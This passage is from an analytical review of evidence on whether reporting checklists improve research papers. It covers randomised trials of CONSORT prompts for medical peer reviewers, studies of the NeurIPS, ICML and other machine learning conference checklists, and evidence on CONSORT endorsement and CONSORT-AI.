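| Manuscripts randomised | 510 | 245 |
| Published and analysed | 243 | 178 |
| Items reported, with the email | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Items reported, without it | 66.6% | 45.6% |
| Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Neither trial found a clear effect. A small benefit remains possible, but not one as large as the researchers had hoped. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* (Speich, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), the protocol for the first trial, considered a rise from 56% to 70% of items, but a gain of 14 points lies far outside the interval. In CONSORT-PR, 48% of manuscripts in each group were published, so the email did not work by getting badly reported papers rejected either.

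Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are unpaid and already busy, may be unwilling to take on another task. Reviewers also tend to be experts in the same subject as the authors, and may know no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do. Reviewers may also have asked for the missing details, and authors failed to supply them. The trials measured only the published papers, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right.

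Reviewers may also have overlooked the email. The researchers could not add the list to the usual instructions in the journals' software, so it arrived separately, a weakness anticipated in the protocol. NeurIPS avoids this problem by putting the checklist in the paper. But the email explicitly asked reviewers to check ten items, which is more than inviting them to use the form if they like.

Two other trials had similar results. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* sent reviewers of a random half of 129 papers a letter suggesting that they use a reporting guideline. These papers improved by 0.9 points more than the others (−0.3 to 2.1) on a quality scale from 36 to 180. The journal never asked reviewers whether they had used the guideline, so many of them may have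 ignored it.

In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers at 13 high-impact journals relevant details from clinical trial registries, rather than a task. Researchers are supposed to register a trial in advance and state which outcome they will measure, so that they can't later switch to one that looks better. Published outcomes matched the registered ones no more often than before. The estimated difference was −6%, but its 90% interval ran from −27% to 15%, so this trial is much weaker evidence of no effect than the two email trials.

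### Giving the job to a specialist

In the second part of the Spanish trial, the journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers for a random half of the papers. This worked much better. Papers reviewed only by clinicians gained about 4.5 points between submission and the final version, while those also reviewed by a statistician gained 9 to 11. Cobo and colleagues estimated the effect at 5.5 points (4.3 to 6.7).

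The same journal then tested the expert and the guideline together. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues' *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011) randomised 92 papers. Of these, 51 received an extra review from a senior statistician, who checked them against the relevant guideline and asked for whatever was missing. He made an average of 13.5 suggestions per paper. Overall quality rose by 0.25 points more on a five-point scale than with ordinary review, but the interval (−0.05 to 0.54) includes zero. More papers improved with the extra review (43% against 20%), yet Cobo and colleagues wrote that the benefit was "not definitively demonstrated". Speich and colleagues later cited this trial as one of two showing a strong improvement in completeness, which overstates the result.

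Authors in that trial followed the guideline-based suggestions less closely than suggestions from ordinary reviewers. The researchers think some requests come too late. A team that never planned how many patients it needed can't supply a sample size calculation at the revision stage, just as a machine learning team can't run four more seeds once its computing budget is gone.

The other trial that Speich and colleagues had in mind is *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020). A PhD student who knew CONSORT well checked submissions to *BMJ Open* for eight items, using the authors' own checklists to find the relevant passages. He listed specific requests, which the editor sent to the authors with the reviews. Revised papers in this group reported on average 1.43 more of the eight items than papers with ordinary review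 (0.31 to 2.58). Authors revised nine papers after receiving his requests, and six of those papers reported all eight items.

That is a large effect, but the trial had only 24 manuscripts, one journal and one checker, and it measured exactly the items he had asked for. The journal also rejected six manuscripts after review, so the researchers had to assume final scores for them. The effect disappears under the least favourable assumption, but that requires a perfect score for the three rejected papers with ordinary review and no improvement in the three with his requests. Without the six papers, the effect is 1.75 items.

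The trial also shows that authors' answers can be useful even if they aren't true. The student used the checklist to find the relevant passages in the paper, then judged them for himself.

A specialist may not need much experience. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each took a short online course, then checked one manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool that breaks CONSORT items into specific yes-or-no questions. The study, which was not a randomised trial, compared the juniors' findings and the original journal reviewers' reports with the judgement of experienced researchers who had read the same manuscripts.

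The juniors caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, and the original reviewers caught 20%. The juniors also wrongly flagged more of the adequate items, 39% against 23% for the original reviewers. The original reviewers were therefore about as likely to raise a concern about an adequate item as about an incomplete one, so their comments gave almost no indication of what was missing. The comparison is partly unfair to them, because the juniors had to answer a question about every item, while Chauvin and colleagues counted an original reviewer's silence as approval. But authors also get silence from reviewers who don't check, and all of these journals endorsed CONSORT.

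*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. It found that adding a statistician improved papers by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98), while the effect of checklists was 0.19 and could have been zero (−0.22 to 0.61). However, the checklist figure averages the 2007 letter, which reviewers could ignore, with the 2011 trial, in which a statistician applied the guideline to every paper, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of either.

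The main obstacle to using specialists is time. The student in the *BMJ Open* trial needed 87 minutes per paper to check eight items. At that rate, checking all 6,743 submissions to NeurIPS 2019 would have taken almost 9,800 hours. Checking only the accepted papers would have taken about 2,100 hours, slightly more than one person's working year, which a conference of that size could probably fund. Asking ordinary reviewers to do the checks would add no direct cost, but Blanco and colleagues report that some journal editors fear reviewers would then comment less on whether a study is new or important.

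Language models could reduce the time needed. In its *AI reviewing experiment*, NeurIPS compares unassisted reviews with reviews by people who can consult a model, either freely or with structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. This design can show whether a model's help improves reviews, but someone would have to read the final papers, as the medical researchers did, to find out whether authors then report more.

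## Did machine learning papers report more after checklists were introduced?

Papers at the main machine learning conferences now include much more of the information the checklists cover than they did in 2014. It is harder to tell whether the checklists caused this, because authors were already sharing more code and data every year before any of these conferences required a checklist.

### Early signs of a rise

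Fewer than half of the final papers at NeurIPS 2018 linked to code. In 2019, the first year of the compulsory checklist, 74.4% did. Pineau and colleagues counted this among several encouraging signs, though they had no conclusive evidence that their reforms had improved the papers.

The checklist is probably not the main reason for this jump, because NeurIPS introduced a code policy in the same year. In 2018 it had allowed authors to upload code with their supplementary material, but in 2019 it expected code for accepted papers with experiments on a new algorithm. Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary code policy seemed to be enough for now.

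ICML had no checklist in 2019, but it strongly encouraged authors to submit code and promised to consider code when deciding on papers. 67% of its final papers had code. A code policy without a checklist may therefore achieve most of the change seen at NeurIPS, although Pineau and colleagues give no 2018 figure for ICML for comparison.

The 2018 papers are also an imperfect baseline because NeurIPS tried out the checklist on their final versions. If the trial prompted some authors to add a link, the comparison understates the checklist's effect.

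In an earlier study, researchers read 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018 and recorded which of ten items each one reported. Magnusson and colleagues compared these results with the checklist answers for accepted papers at the four language conferences of 2020 and 2021. Eight of the ten items had become more common.

The two sets of figures measure different things, since readers checked the 2018 papers, while the later figures come from authors describing their own papers. If authors overstated every item as much as the 71.5% confirmation rate for code at NeurIPS might suggest, 56% of them would answer Yes for an item that was really in 40% of papers. The comparison would then show a rise of 16 points even if nothing had changed. The 2018 sample is also small, so for an item that about half of the papers report, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 14 points in each direction.

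Magnusson and colleagues note that the 2018 rates may also be too high, because that sample included only papers with experimental results, to which more of the checklist items apply. They describe the increase only as possible.

They also found that answers hardly differed between the four conferences and concluded that reporting had stagnated after an initial rise. But all four conferences already had the checklist, so a single jump in 2020 followed by a plateau would produce the same pattern. To find out what happened, researchers would need to measure papers from before and after the checklist's introduction in the same way.

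### Eleven years of papers from five conferences

For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues collected all 56,800 main-conference papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The yearly total grew from 1,206 to 12,026 over that period. They excluded theoretical papers, which left 52,328.

There were too many papers to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label whether each paper reported each of seven items and to quote the passage that supported each label. They had refined the model's instructions on 400 papers that people had already labelled. They then labelled another 160 papers, chosen at random from the full set, to measure how often the model was right.

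| Item | What counted as reporting it | Model's accuracy on the 160 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | A labelled algorithm, or steps laid out like code | 94.4% |
| Open code | A link to the code, or a statement that it is in the supplement | 93.1% |
| Open datasets | A well-known public dataset, or a link or full citation to one | 94.4% |
| Dataset splits | Exact shares or counts, or a standard split | 87.5% |
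| Hardware | Specific details, such as the model of processor | 97.5% |
| Software | Names with version numbers | 96.3% |
| Experiment setup | Specific hyperparameter values or training settings | 80.0% |

The model marked experiment setup as reported too often. In about a quarter of the papers it marked this way, the human reader had not found enough detail. None of the seven items covers error bars, limitations or risks, so the study provides no evidence about those parts of the checklists.

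If the model makes the same mistakes every year, they make a trend harder to see but don't create one. Mistakes that become more or less common over time are a bigger problem because they can create a false trend, and 160 papers, about three for each conference and year, are too few to detect such a change.

Printed checklists could cause an apparent increase in reporting. In one NeurIPS 2022 paper, the model took a Yes on the printed checklist as evidence of open code, but the human reader found no code. Printed checklists seem to have since become almost universal at NeurIPS. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) counted 684 NeurIPS papers without a web address in 2023 and only two in 2024, probably because the checklist form contains web addresses.

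Even so, the overall improvement is too large for this kind of error to explain. The share of papers reporting at least five of the seven items rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. Open code rose from 13% to 69%, and open datasets from 68% to 91%. Coakley and colleagues estimate from these figures that more results would now reproduce, though they did not rerun any experiments.

### How many papers really share code?

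The 69% depends heavily on what counts as sharing. Three studies arrived at very different figures for 2024:

| Study | What counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| *Paper2Code* (2025) | A GitHub link in the abstract | 19.5% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | A repository that downloads and contains code for training or testing | 49% |
| Coakley and colleagues | A link or a clear statement in the paper | 69% |

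The lower two figures cover all accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while the highest covers only empirical papers and adds AAAI and IJCAI. That explains part of the gap. But Hicsonmez and colleagues also found many broken links and some repositories that contained only a short description. Their counts for the three conferences give a combined rate of 49%, which is the better figure for a reader who wants to run the code.

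Hicsonmez and colleagues' data start in 2021, two years after NeurIPS introduced its checklist, so they don't show whether reporting changed at that point. They can be used to compare conferences with different rules. Magnusson and colleagues report that CVPR, a computer vision conference, provides a checklist but does not collect the answers.

| Papers with working code | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
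|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 51% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 38% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| CVPR | 39% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| ICML | 31% | 40% | 42% | 44% | 44% |

ICLR had the highest rate of code sharing in every year, although it asks authors only for an optional statement. A compulsory checklist is evidently not necessary for a high rate. NeurIPS caught up between 2022 and 2024, but that was several years after it introduced its checklist.

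Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts show that code sharing levelled off at most of the conferences in 2025, though they write that it declined markedly at all of them. It stayed level at ICML and fell by one or two percentage points at NeurIPS, ICLR and CVPR. The only substantial fall was at ICCV, another vision conference, from 48% in 2023 to 41%.

### Did reporting rise faster after the checklists?

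For each conference and item, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to the yearly percentages before the checklist and another to those after it. Each line's slope is the average change per year, in percentage points. If the checklist sped up reporting, the second line should be steeper.

Hardware reporting at NeurIPS changed the most. From 2014 to 2018, the share of papers that described their hardware rose by 0.81 percentage points a year, or about 3 points in total. From 2019 to 2024, it rose by 11.74 points a year, or about 59 points in total.

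But this was an exception. Across the five conferences and seven items, the second slope was steeper than the first in only 15 of 35 pairs.

| Conference | First year with a checklist | Years of data from then on | Items that rose faster | Hardware slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 6 | 5 of 7 | 0.81 → 11.74 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4 | 4 of 7 | −0.34 → 1.23 |
| ICLR (optional statement) | 2022 | 3 | 3 of 7 | 1.62 → 2.17 |
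| ICML | 2023 | 2 | 2 of 7 | 1.56 → 7.35 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4 | 1 of 7 | 1.05 → 1.92 |

If checklists had no effect and each slope were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 15 of the 35 slopes would rise 84% of the time (p = 0.84). At least 23 would have had to rise for a p-value below 0.05. Coakley and colleagues concluded that checklists did not systematically improve reporting, and that better reporting reflects a broader movement towards open science that was already under way.

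The second conclusion fits code and data well. Across all five conferences, open code was rising by 4.2 points a year before 2019, and open datasets by 3.5. The conclusion doesn't fit hardware reporting, which rose by only 0.5 points a year before 2019 and by 7.6 afterwards. Pseudocode and software details were becoming slightly rarer before 2019, so they had no earlier improvement to continue.

AAAI's poor result may reflect how quickly its papers were already improving. The share with dataset splits had been rising by 5.1 points a year and the share with open datasets by 4.7, so the checklist had to beat a fast trend to count as a success. The result would otherwise be surprising, because *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that AAAI considers its assessment of the checklist when deciding which papers to accept, which should give authors a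 strong reason to report more.

### Problems with comparing slopes

Few items can keep rising that fast, because no share can exceed 100%. If 90% of papers already use open datasets, the slope over the next five years can't be more than 2 points a year, however good the checklist is. The practical limit is lower, since some datasets contain medical records or other private information. For common items, we should expect slopes to fall over time even if checklists help, so expecting half of the slopes to rise is too strict a test.

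A checklist could also raise reporting all at once. Suppose the share of papers reporting an item rises by 2 points a year, from 20% to 28%, in the five years before a checklist, and by 1 point a year, from 50% to 54%, in the five years after. The slower rise would count against the checklist, even though the old trend would have reached only 38% by the last year. A sudden jump is at least as plausible as a gradual acceleration, since a form becomes compulsory on a particular date.

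Something like this may have happened with code. Across the five conferences, open code rose by 56 points between 2014 and 2024. The two slopes account for about 46 of these points (4 × 4.24 + 5 × 5.76), which leaves about 10 for the single year between 2018 and 2019, roughly twice the usual gain. This calculation is rough because the fitted lines don't pass exactly through the first and last figures. If there was a jump, the code policies at NeurIPS and ICML explain it at least as well as the NeurIPS checklist does. The test doesn't count such a jump, whatever its cause.

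The test also ignores the size of each change. The slope for open code at AAAI barely fell, from 4.47 to 4.42, but this counts against checklists as much as the large rise in hardware reporting at NeurIPS counts for them. On average, slopes rose by 2.6 points a year at NeurIPS and fell by 1.4 at the other four conferences.

ICML's results are particularly weak evidence. There are only two years of data after the checklist, so the second "trend" is the difference between 2023 and 2024. For an item that half of the papers report, chance differences between two years' papers could easily move that figure by 1.5 points. Four of ICML's seven slopes changed by less than 1 point, so the direction of those changes means very little. The starting date is also doubtful. Coakley and colleagues use 2023, but ICML had already adapted the NeurIPS checklist in 2020, so some of the years they count as before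 the checklist came after it.

Some of the 35 comparisons don't test a checklist. ICLR's statement is optional and mentions only code and data. The other conferences also left out some items, such as pseudocode at NeurIPS. Coakley and colleagues list what each conference asked for, and 26 of the 35 comparisons involve a requested item. Reporting rose faster in 12 of those 26 (46%) and in three of the other nine (33%). The difference favors checklists, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

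The p-value is also calculated as if the 35 results were independent, but the same papers supply all seven items for a conference, and the same researchers submit to several conferences. A team that becomes more careful about describing its experiments will probably start reporting both its software and its settings. The study therefore contains less information than 35 independent comparisons would.

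Changes in the research itself could also affect the slopes. Most of the model's errors on dataset splits involved papers that used no validation set, which the model wrongly treated as incomplete reporting. If more researchers now test existing models without tuning them, their papers would seem to report splits less often. This might partly explain why reporting of splits grew more slowly or declined at every conference except NeurIPS.

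Finally, authors choose where to submit, and Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this. If authors who dislike checklists avoid conferences that have them, reporting at those conferences will improve even if nobody changes their habits. Authors do not appear to have left NeurIPS in large numbers, since submissions rose sharply in the checklist's first compulsory year, but such growth also brings in many new authors, who may report more or less than the old ones.

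### No evidence of an effect, or evidence of no effect?

Coakley and colleagues' test would probably have missed a moderate effect. If checklists made 60% of slopes steeper, the test would give a significant result only about 30% of the time, even with 35 independent comparisons. With a p-value of 0.84, the data are compatible with no effect but also with a useful one, particularly if it came as a jump.

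The results count against the most optimistic view, that a checklist makes authors report steadily more of everything on it. Software is the best example because it had plenty of room to improve. Only 46 of the 325 empirical papers (14%) in the original hand-labelled set gave software versions. AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS all asked about software, but after their checklists arrived, reporting of it changed by only −0.9, 0.7 and 1.6 points a year, respectively.

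To show that checklists have no effect or a negligible one, researchers would have to estimate how much reporting changed compared with what would have happened without checklists, and find that the plausible values fall in a narrow range around zero. Coakley and colleagues have yearly percentages for every conference, so they could look for jumps as well as changes in slope. They would still need to separate the checklists' effect from that of the code policies and other reforms introduced with them.

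### Why hardware?

Hardware reporting was the only item to rise faster at all five conferences. That alone is not very strong evidence. If each slope independently had an even chance of rising, at least one of the seven items would rise faster at all five about 20% of the time. The size of the increase at NeurIPS is much stronger evidence, because hardware reporting at ICML and ICLR rose by only about 1.6 points a year in the periods before their own reforms, even though those periods include the first few years of the NeurIPS checklist.

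The printed checklist probably explains little of the increase, because the model had to find specific details and a bare Yes should not have counted. One NeurIPS paper's checklist cited a section for computing resources, but that section named no hardware, and the model correctly marked the item as missing. In the NeurIPS 2022 paper mentioned above, it wrongly counted a note thanking a computing centre as a description of hardware. Overall, the model was still most accurate on hardware.

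Some of the rise would probably have happened without a checklist, as researchers came to depend on GPUs, the processors on which they train most models. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The share that named a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%.

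EMNLP was already asking authors about their computing infrastructure in 2020, so most of this growth came after the question first appeared. Later changes to the form may have contributed, but so may wider use of GPUs, since a team that doesn't use a GPU has none to report. Still, EMNLP's rise of 27 points in five years is less than half the rate at NeurIPS, so a general trend towards GPUs seems unlikely to explain the whole NeurIPS increase.

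The most likely reason a checklist would affect hardware more than other items is that hardware is easy to report. Authors know which GPU they used, can name it in one sentence, and rarely have a reason to keep it secret. Many had probably never thought to mention it. A reminder is much less likely to change the mind of a company that doesn't want to release its code, and authors who were willing to share theirs were increasingly doing so anyway.

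Software versions are almost as easy to report, so ease can't be the whole explanation. But NeurIPS asked about software in 2019 only as part of its question on code, and teams that share their code often list the versions in a file alongside it. Coakley and colleagues examined only the papers, so they would have missed those lists.

NeurIPS also asks for much more than the name of a GPU, including the memory and running time of each experiment, an estimate of the total computing used, and whether the project needed more computing than the paper reports, for instance for failed experiments. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) answers Yes to this question, and its entire justification is that the paper specifies the type of GPU. Coakley and colleagues' measure would give such a paper full credit for hardware, although a reader could not tell from that detail whether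 repeating the work would take an afternoon or a month.

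## What has CONSORT changed in medical journals?

Medical researchers have repeatedly found that reports of randomised trials have become much more complete since CONSORT appeared in 1996, and that they tend to be more complete in journals that endorse it. Neither pattern proves that CONSORT was the cause, and many reports still leave out details that readers need to judge a trial.

### What an omitted detail can hide

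CONSORT has two parts, a checklist and a diagram showing how many patients entered each group, dropped out and counted towards the results. The current checklist has 30 items, from the title to the trial's limitations. Several cover ways a trial can produce a false result. One of these items covers allocation concealment, which means keeping recruiters from knowing which group the next patient will join.

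Researchers first generate an unpredictable list of treatment assignments, then hide it from the people who recruit participants. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the handbook that accompanies the checklist, researchers can always hide this list. Blinding, which hides the treatment after assignment, is impossible in some trials, such as a comparison of surgery with exercise.

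Recruiters can undermine even a random list if they learn the next assignment in advance. Many teams put each assignment in a numbered envelope. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out that recruiters may be able to hold the envelope up to a light, or open and reseal it. In a trial without blinding, they can sometimes work out the next assignment from earlier ones. For example, if the list comes in blocks of four, with two patients per treatment, anyone who knows the first three assignments in a block can work out the fourth.

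Suppose a trial tests a drug that does nothing. With or without it, 60% of mildly ill patients and 20% of severely ill patients recover. Recruiters who believe in the drug check which group the next patient will join and steer milder cases towards the drug, so the drug group has 60 mild and 40 severe cases and the other group has the reverse. 44 of 100 patients recover in the drug group and 36 of 100 in the other, so the team reports a benefit of 8 percentage points. If the team reports only that it "randomised" the patients, readers can't tell this trial from a sound one.

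*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) combined seven studies of how much allocation concealment affects trial results. Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment gave odds ratios 0.90 times those of well-concealed trials on the same question (95% interval 0.84 to 0.97). If the well-concealed trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, the other trials would typically find a cut of 28%. But the bias does not appear in every field. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found a ratio of 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04).

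A team may also have concealed its assignments properly without reporting it. Researchers who checked trial protocols found such cases. A missing description therefore doesn't show that a trial is biased, but without one, readers can't rule out bias.

### Journals with and without CONSORT

The main evidence on endorsement is a systematic review published in two summaries. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* (Turner, Moher and colleagues, 2011) gave early results. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised the final version for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. Both drew on 50 studies that had counted CONSORT items in published trials, and compared 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details of blinding and a total score.

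| | 2011 summary | 2012 Cochrane version |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the 50 studies | 16,222 | 16,604 |
| Outcomes better in endorsing journals | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Differences that were statistically significant | 7 | 5 |
| Risk ratio for allocation concealment | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Interval around it | 1.37 to 2.40 (95%) | 1.25 to 2.61 (99%) |

The two intervals reflect the same uncertainty, but the Cochrane one is wider because it is a 99% interval rather than a 95% one. Turner and colleagues chose 99% because the studies were of doubtful quality and varied a lot. The stricter standard probably also explains why the number of significant differences fell from seven to five. If the two kinds of journal reported equally well, we would expect only about 0.3 significant differences by chance across 27 outcomes at a 1% threshold, far fewer than five.

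A risk ratio is one percentage divided by another. If 36 of 100 trials in endorsing journals describe allocation concealment and 20 of 100 in non-endorsing journals do, the ratio is 36/20, or 1.8. This is a gain of 16 percentage points, which can also be described as "80% more". In this example, 64 of the 100 trials in endorsing journals still don't describe allocation concealment.

*Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* (Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) reports that the real percentages were 45% in endorsing journals and 22% in the others. Dividing these gives about 2.0, while the meta-analysis gives 1.81. The two ratios differ because a meta-analysis calculates a ratio within each study and then averages the ratios, so it compares trials that the same team assessed in the same way.

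The ratios also depend on how common an item already is. For explaining the background to a trial, endorsing journals did better by a ratio of only 1.07. If 90% of trials already include an item, the ratio can't exceed 1.11. The ratios were larger for items that authors often omit, such as how they chose the sample size (1.61) and how they generated the random list (1.59).

The evidence is weaker than the total of 16,604 trials suggests. The result on concealment comes from 16 studies covering 2,396 trials, and the result for a typical outcome comes from just six studies. The results of the 16 studies also varied more than chance would explain, so 1.81 is an average of quite different results. Three of the five people who wrote the 2012 summary led the development of CONSORT, which they disclosed.

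### Would these journals have done better anyway?

None of the 50 studies assigned endorsement at random. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also attract more experienced trial teams, employ statisticians or reject more papers, and any of these could produce better reports.

In *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) scored 75 trials of diets and supplements for people with mild cognitive impairment on 37 items. Trials with CONSORT endorsement scored 21.4 on average, and the others 18.8. Other differences between the trials may explain much of this gap. After the researchers adjusted for year of publication, sample size, trial registration and other characteristics, it shrank from 2.6 points to 1.1, and its interval (−0.9 to 3.0) included zero.

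Xu and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. CONSORT itself requires authors to report registration and say where readers can find the protocol, and the analysis adjusted for both. If a journal's endorsement prompted authors to do these things, the adjustment removed part of the effect that Xu and colleagues were trying to measure. They also use "endorsement" inconsistently, sometimes for a journal's policy and sometimes for a mention of CONSORT in the paper.

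Trials of medical AI offer a better clue. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of CONSORT, added 14 items for these trials, such as the version of the algorithm. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 of them, 30 in journals that required ordinary CONSORT and 35 in journals that did not. The median trial met 92% of the ordinary items in journals with the requirement and 81% in journals without it. But trials in journals with the requirement also did better on the AI items, 86% to 79%, although ordinary CONSORT doesn't include them.

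The requirement didn't cover those extra items. It may have made authors more careful in general, but the simpler explanation is that journals with requirements also have stricter editors or better authors. If so, this advantage probably also explains a good part of the 11-point gap on the ordinary items.

As with conferences, comparing journals could understate the effect, because authors carry their reporting habits from one journal to another. Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical trial registration and CONSORT adherence in obstetrics and gynecology journals*, checked 1,219 trials in English-language journals for the CONSORT flow diagram. Their counts work out to 86% of trials with a diagram in journals that require CONSORT and 81% in journals that don't, so the diagram has evidently become normal almost everywhere in that field.

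*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written by the people who maintain CONSORT, cites the Cochrane review in its favour but adds that "a causal effect cannot be proven".

### From a sentence to a required form

A journal can count as endorsing CONSORT without requiring authors to use it. Turner and colleagues counted any journal that had published a supportive editorial, recommended or required CONSORT in its instructions, or made authors submit the checklist or diagram. They also wanted to know whether editors checked that authors had complied, but found too little information to analyse.

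Shamseer and colleagues read the instructions for authors of 168 leading medical journals in 2014. CONSORT appeared in 63% of them, up from 38% in 2007 and 22% in 2003. Of the 106 journals that mentioned it, 44 required authors to use it, 56 recommended it and six were unclear. Only 38 journals, or 23% of the 168, required authors to submit a completed checklist. Just 11 mentioned the separate version for cluster trials, which may partly explain why authors so often fill in the wrong checklist.

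If most endorsing journals only recommend CONSORT, the Cochrane figures mainly measure the effect of a recommendation and provide little evidence of what would happen if editors enforced it.

In *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties*, Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues (2026) graded 20 journals' policies on reporting guidelines from 1 (no mention) to 6 (a compulsory checklist with explicit checks and consequences). They then counted how many papers named a reporting guideline. Journals with stricter policies had slightly higher rates, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and could be due to chance.

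The three journals at the top level differed widely, so a strict rule in the instructions doesn't guarantee that authors will follow it. At *JAMA Ophthalmology*, 84 papers named a guideline, more than the 70 that the researchers thought needed one. At the *American Journal of Ophthalmology*, 51 of 264 did, and at *Rheumatology* only 7% did.

The study can't settle the matter, partly because the researchers read the journals' policies in October 2025 but used papers from 2019 for 15 of the 20 journals, when the policies may have been different. Naming a guideline is also a poor measure of following it. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* examined trials for a blood vessel disease. Only three of them mentioned following the CONSORT checklist, yet the typical trial met 83% of its items.

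### The 2025 revision

CONSORT's developers revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. In the latest revision, they aimed to reflect new research methods and users' comments, and to match the wording of SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols, so that authors can describe a trial consistently from plan to publication. They surveyed 317 people, mostly methodologists, about possible changes, and 30 experts then discussed the results over two days.

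Hopewell and colleagues added seven items to CONSORT, rewrote three and deleted one. A new section on open science covers registration, the protocol, funding and data sharing. Authors must now say where and how others can get the de-identified patient data, statistical code and other materials. This brings CONSORT closer to the machine learning checklists, which have included code and data from the start. Other new items cover how the team looked for harms, how it handled missing data and whether patients received the treatment as planned.

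The revision also addresses vague wording, which probably causes some of the mismatches between authors' checklists and their papers. An expanded version of the checklist breaks each item into bullet points, modeled on the online tool that helped junior reviewers find missing details. Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing where each item appears, but journals still decide whether to require one.

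It is too early to measure the revision's effect, since many trials take years to complete and publish. Some researchers already score older papers with the new list. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, for example, applies it to a Korean nursing journal's trials from 2011 to 2024. Low scores on the new items in such studies don't show a failure to comply, because the papers predate those items.

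### How complete are trial reports now?

*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check 21,041 open-access trial papers against the 2010 CONSORT checklist. Trials published between 1966 and 1990 reported 27% of the items on average. The share rose to 34% in the 1990s, about 45% in the 2000s and 57% from 2010 to 2024.

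Much of the rise came after 1996, but so did other reforms. In 2004, for example, a group of leading editors announced that trials would have to be registered in advance to be considered for publication, which forced teams to write down their methods early. The audit has no comparison group, so it can't separate CONSORT's effect from theirs.

The true level may be somewhat higher than 57%. In a test on 50 papers that people had already labelled, the model missed about a quarter of the items present, though the researchers later discarded its less confident judgements. Human reviewers who checked its work on 70 other papers rated 81% of its assessments correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong.

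Allocation concealment remains one of the worst-reported items. The model found that only 16% of papers across all years described the method. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a larger evaluation, of more than 176,000 trials, in which the share rose from 5% in 1966–90 to 19% in 2010–18. In the nutrition trials that Xu and colleagues read by hand, it was 33%. These figures differ because the researchers sampled different journals and fields and required different amounts of detail. Still, in all three sets of trials, most authors did not report this precaution, which can usually be described in a sentence.

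### Trials of AI systems

Results for CONSORT-AI seem to conflict. Martindale and colleagues found that the median trial met 90% of all items, ordinary and AI-specific. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) assessed 74 reports, nearly all on language models, and its counts give an overall rate of 49%.

Most of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Ko and colleagues looked only at the 14 AI items, split each into questions, and gave credit only if a paper answered all of them. Martindale and colleagues judged each item as a whole and counted items that did not apply as met. For the item on how researchers obtained and selected the data they fed into the system, Ko and colleagues report 12% and Martindale and colleagues report 97%. Giving credit for partial answers raises the 12% to 46%.

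The two studies found that similar shares of trials reported the algorithm's version, 20% in the earlier study and 23% in the later one. The version matters because companies keep updating their models. If a paper says only that patients used ChatGPT, readers can't tell which model it was or test it again.

Few authors seem to use CONSORT-AI. Only 3 of the 52 journals in the earlier study required or recommended it, and only 9 of the 74 later reports cited it. Those nine included 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. This is weak evidence that citing the guideline helped, because there were so few papers and careful authors are more likely to cite a guideline. The two groups differed clearly on only two items, access to the system and how people handled its input. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI were not clearly better at stating the system's version.

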